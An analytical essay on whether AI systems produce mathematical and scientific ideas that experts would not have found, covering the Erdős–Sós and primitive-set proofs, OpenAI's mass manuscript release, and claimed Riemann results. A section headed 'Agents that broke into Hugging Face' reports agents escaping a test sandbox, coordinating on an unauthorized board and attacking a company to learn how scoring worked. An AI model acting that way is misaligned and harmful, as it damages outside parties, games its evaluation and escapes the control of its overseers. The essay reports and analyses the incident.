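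One natural approach is to fit the tree into the graph piece by piece. *The Erdős-Sós conjecture in dense graphs* (2026) does this by cutting the tree into smaller trees and packing them into pairs of regions where the connections are evenly spread. Its authors had the paper ready before they heard of Astra's proof. In 2015 four mathematicians announced an elaborate proof for large k that used a related tool, but they never shared it publicly.

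Astra counted instead. Adamczewski and Bloom summarize its argument, which goes as follows for a graph with m connections:

1. List every ordering of the n points together with one connection from the first point to a later one. Each connection can start from either end, and the other n − 1 points can come in any order, so the list has 2m(n − 1)! entries.
2. For any tree T with k points, a proof by induction shows that the list has at most C(T) + (k − 2)n! entries. Here C(T) counts the entries in which the points up to the end of the chosen connection contain a copy of T rooted at the first point.
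3. If the graph contains no copy of T, then C(T) is zero. It follows that 2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!, so m is at most (k − 2)n/2. A graph with more connections must therefore contain T.

The proof shows that the graph contains the tree without having to locate it. *A short proof of the Erdős–Sós Conjecture* (2026), which simplifies the argument, calls it "very ingenious and surprising", and *Erdős-Sós via random cyclic orderings* (2026) describes the announcement as "a shock to many". The first remark is about the method and comes from people able to judge it. Neither paper claims that no specialist would have tried such a count, but nobody had found this one in six decades of attention to the conjecture. Of the five solutions, this one comes closest to meeting the standard.

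The proof was also easy to learn from, which shows that an unusual approach need not be hard to follow once someone has pointed it out. Within weeks, several groups had explained, simplified or extended the proof. *Are trees really just butterflies in disguise?* (2026), by a team that had been working on a related conjecture without AI, adapts the argument by hand to prove that conjecture too.

### Tools from neighbouring fields

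The clearest testimony about how a model reached its solution concerns an earlier Erdős problem, on primitive sets. A set is primitive if no number in it divides another. The problem asks how large the sum of 1/(a log a) over the members a of such a set can be when they are all very large. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*, Terence Tao said that everyone who had worked on the problem began with the same standard sequence of moves. GPT-5.4 Pro instead started with a formula that specialists in neighbouring areas knew well but nobody had tried on a question like this. Physics World contrasts this with earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems, which used standard techniques.

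The new ingredient was the von Mangoldt function Λ(q), which equals log p if q is a power of a prime p and zero otherwise. Its values over all the divisors of a number n add up to log n. Mathematicians who later turned the idea into a general method used this to define a random walk, which moves from n to n/q with probability

Λ(q) / log n

The walk goes from 12 to 6 or to 3 with probability 28 per cent each, and to 4 with probability 44 per cent. Every number it reaches divides all the earlier ones, so a walk can visit at most one member of a primitive set, and the probabilities of visiting each member add up to at most one. This kind of limit makes it possible to bound the whole set.

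Tao's comment matches the standard almost word for word. The pieces were all familiar, as in the slow-dough plan, but people had overlooked that they belonged together. The model's raw proof was poor, and an expert had to work out its argument.

Other cases are less clear. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which limits how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. People had looked at variations on a square grid. According to MAA's *AI solves an 80 year old Erdős problem*, the model built a more symmetrical grid in a higher dimension and mapped it down to the plane, where it no longer looks like a grid. But in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Melanie Wood said that she and others had recognized very similar ideas in the literature, which the model had not credited.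 Experts made the same complaint to Scientific American about two of the most exciting results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August.

In 2016 Henry Yuen proved a theorem about two players who share entangled particles and play many copies of a game at once. He showed that their chance of winning every copy falls as the number of copies grows, but left open whether it falls exponentially. An OpenAI model proved that it does. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen finds that the proof starts where his paper stopped and overcomes the limits of his strategy with techniques "probably known, in some collective fashion" to specialists in two other branches of mathematics. No single person may have known them all. A model with wide knowledge has an advantage in such a case, though it started where Yuen would have.

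People sometimes don't search for something because they believe it doesn't exist. Quanta Magazine describes a mathematical object, discovered with AI, that an influential 1996 paper had declared impossible. Mathematicians now think the paper was wrong. Their shared mistake made this an unusual place to search, but finding the object may not have taken an unusual method.

### Hundreds of manuscripts at once

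On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a much larger set of results from an unreleased model. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, and that the model had tried about 4,000 problems. That is a success rate of about 9 per cent if every group is correct and counts as one problem. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63 per cent of the 372 groups and special cases for another 27 per cent. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of its 68 conjectures by 29 October, many of them through this release.

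The most celebrated manuscript concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis places all these zeros on the line where the real part is 1/2. Mathematicians could previously exclude zeros only from a region that narrows as the imaginary part grows. The manuscript proves that none has a real part above 7/8. Roberts, in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University as saying that a human author would receive an instant Fields Medal. Frank Calegari wrote that nobody had imagined proving this without also proving the full hypothesis.

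Both reactions are to the answer, and judgements of the method are less favourable. Leech and colleagues note that the manuscript introduces a new sieve, but that its stated contribution is to make two existing methods of comparison compatible. They quote a reader's verdict of "nothing much" on its originality. According to kwnorton's *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*, a companion manuscript with the weaker bound of 11/12 drew on techniques developed by Alexander Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł. On this evidence the result does not meet the standard, although it may be the most important in the release.

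On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Tao had said in March that mathematicians prize the problem partly because they expect a proof to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. In a letter quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that he had the idea of combining two quite different approaches in a simplified setting and found the right situation to carry them over to, and that Claude then outpaced him. The proof builds on an argument that Sergei Stepanov used for a related problem, which relies on counting certain points several times over. Whole numbers offer no direct equivalent, so Claude proposed imitating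 this with a chain of transformations about √X long for a sum of length X. Alpöge expects this step to astonish other mathematicians.

If they agree, this will be stronger evidence than any of the earlier cases. For now, the testimony comes from a co-discoverer whose employer makes the model, and a person chose the general direction. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, too long for any person to read in full. The organization that develops Lean declared "full confidence" in it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, but specialists had only begun to work out how it works.

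### What the checks cover

About 42 per cent of the main results in the October release had Lean proofs. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts and repaired 14. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still reported three withdrawals at the end of November. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the rest to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some errors, which may be serious.

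A Lean proof establishes that a statement is true, but not that the argument is original, and the argument it checks may differ from the one in the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues found such a mismatch in OpenAI's September solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, an expert who relied on the paper would have judged a different argument from the one the computer checked.

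Many of the papers are also hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the October texts AI slop, and Melissa Lee of Monash University described a colleague who could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. OpenAI claimed a result in late October on Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundations of particle physics, but kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee examined it. Experts can't yet say whether they would have tried these approaches. Some of the unclear manuscripts may contain stranger ideas than the Erdős–Sós proof, or they may contain nothing unusual.

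### Enzymes and machine-learning papers

Mathematical results can be checked exactly, whereas most research depends on experiments and on judging which results matter. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, reported that a group in Copenhagen had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group's account is right, the people best placed to judge this line of research were already pursuing it. The discovery could then be important without being evidence that Claude found a line of research people would have missed.

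Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, ran a fairer test using research questions from unpublished machine-learning papers. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar outcome. Two case studies can't establish a general limit, and experts might occasionally reject an approach because they fail to appreciate it. Still, an unusual plan has to work, and the people who knew these questions best did not accept what the agents produced.

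### Agents that broke into Hugging Face

Some of the most unexpected plans have been unwelcome. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated their behaviour and published its report in August. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

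The strategy is a familiar human one. Students try to learn how an examiner awards marks, strangers on internet forums pool what they know and divide up the work, and computer break-ins are a common crime. The scale of the attack and its disproportion to its purpose were less familiar, because few people would join hundreds of others in attacking a company to learn how a test is marked. OpenAI's evident failure to prevent the attack doesn't by itself show that the plan was unusual, since a developer can overlook a plan that any security expert would recognize. The incident is therefore better evidence that agents will carry out human-typical plans where people would hesitate than that they invent new ones.

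### What outsiders cannot observe

Published results are a selection. In a 2026 lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom cite, Tao observed that companies announce their successes but not their failures. OpenAI described its ten August results as a selection, and Sutherland has asked it to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve in October. Mathematicians then select further by writing about the proofs that surprise them. If only one solution in a hundred took an unexpected route, the 372 groups would still include three or four, and those would attract most of the discussion. A few striking proofs are therefore compatible with a model that nearly always uses standard methods.

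The amount of search is mostly unknown as well. OpenAI said that a single agent produced nearly all the October results from a single prompt. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Sutherland's advice to treat this claim as unverified until others can repeat it with the model. Leech and colleagues found prompts and summaries of the reasoning for only ten results, and the proof about the zeta function did not come from the usual procedure. A single prompt can also set off a lot of work. One that Scientific American examined told the model to delegate to as many as 64 agents and to spend at least eight hours before giving up. A surprising idea might be the first one the model had or one it kept after rejecting thousands. Epoch AI publishes transcripts of some of its own attempts, which could help distinguish these cases, but Astra writes down less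 of its reasoning than earlier models did.

Success rates after training don't show how probable the idea was before training. Astra's one success in three attempts at the Erdős–Sós conjecture is consistent with a true rate from about 1 to 91 per cent, even if the attempts were alike, which they may not have been. That rate describes a trained agent with tools and hours of computation. Its base model might have proposed the same count once in a hundred samples or once in a trillion, and reinforcement learning might have taught the model to try such counts on quite different problems. To find out, researchers would have to sample the base model or calculate the probability it assigns to the decisive steps, and nobody outside OpenAI can do either.
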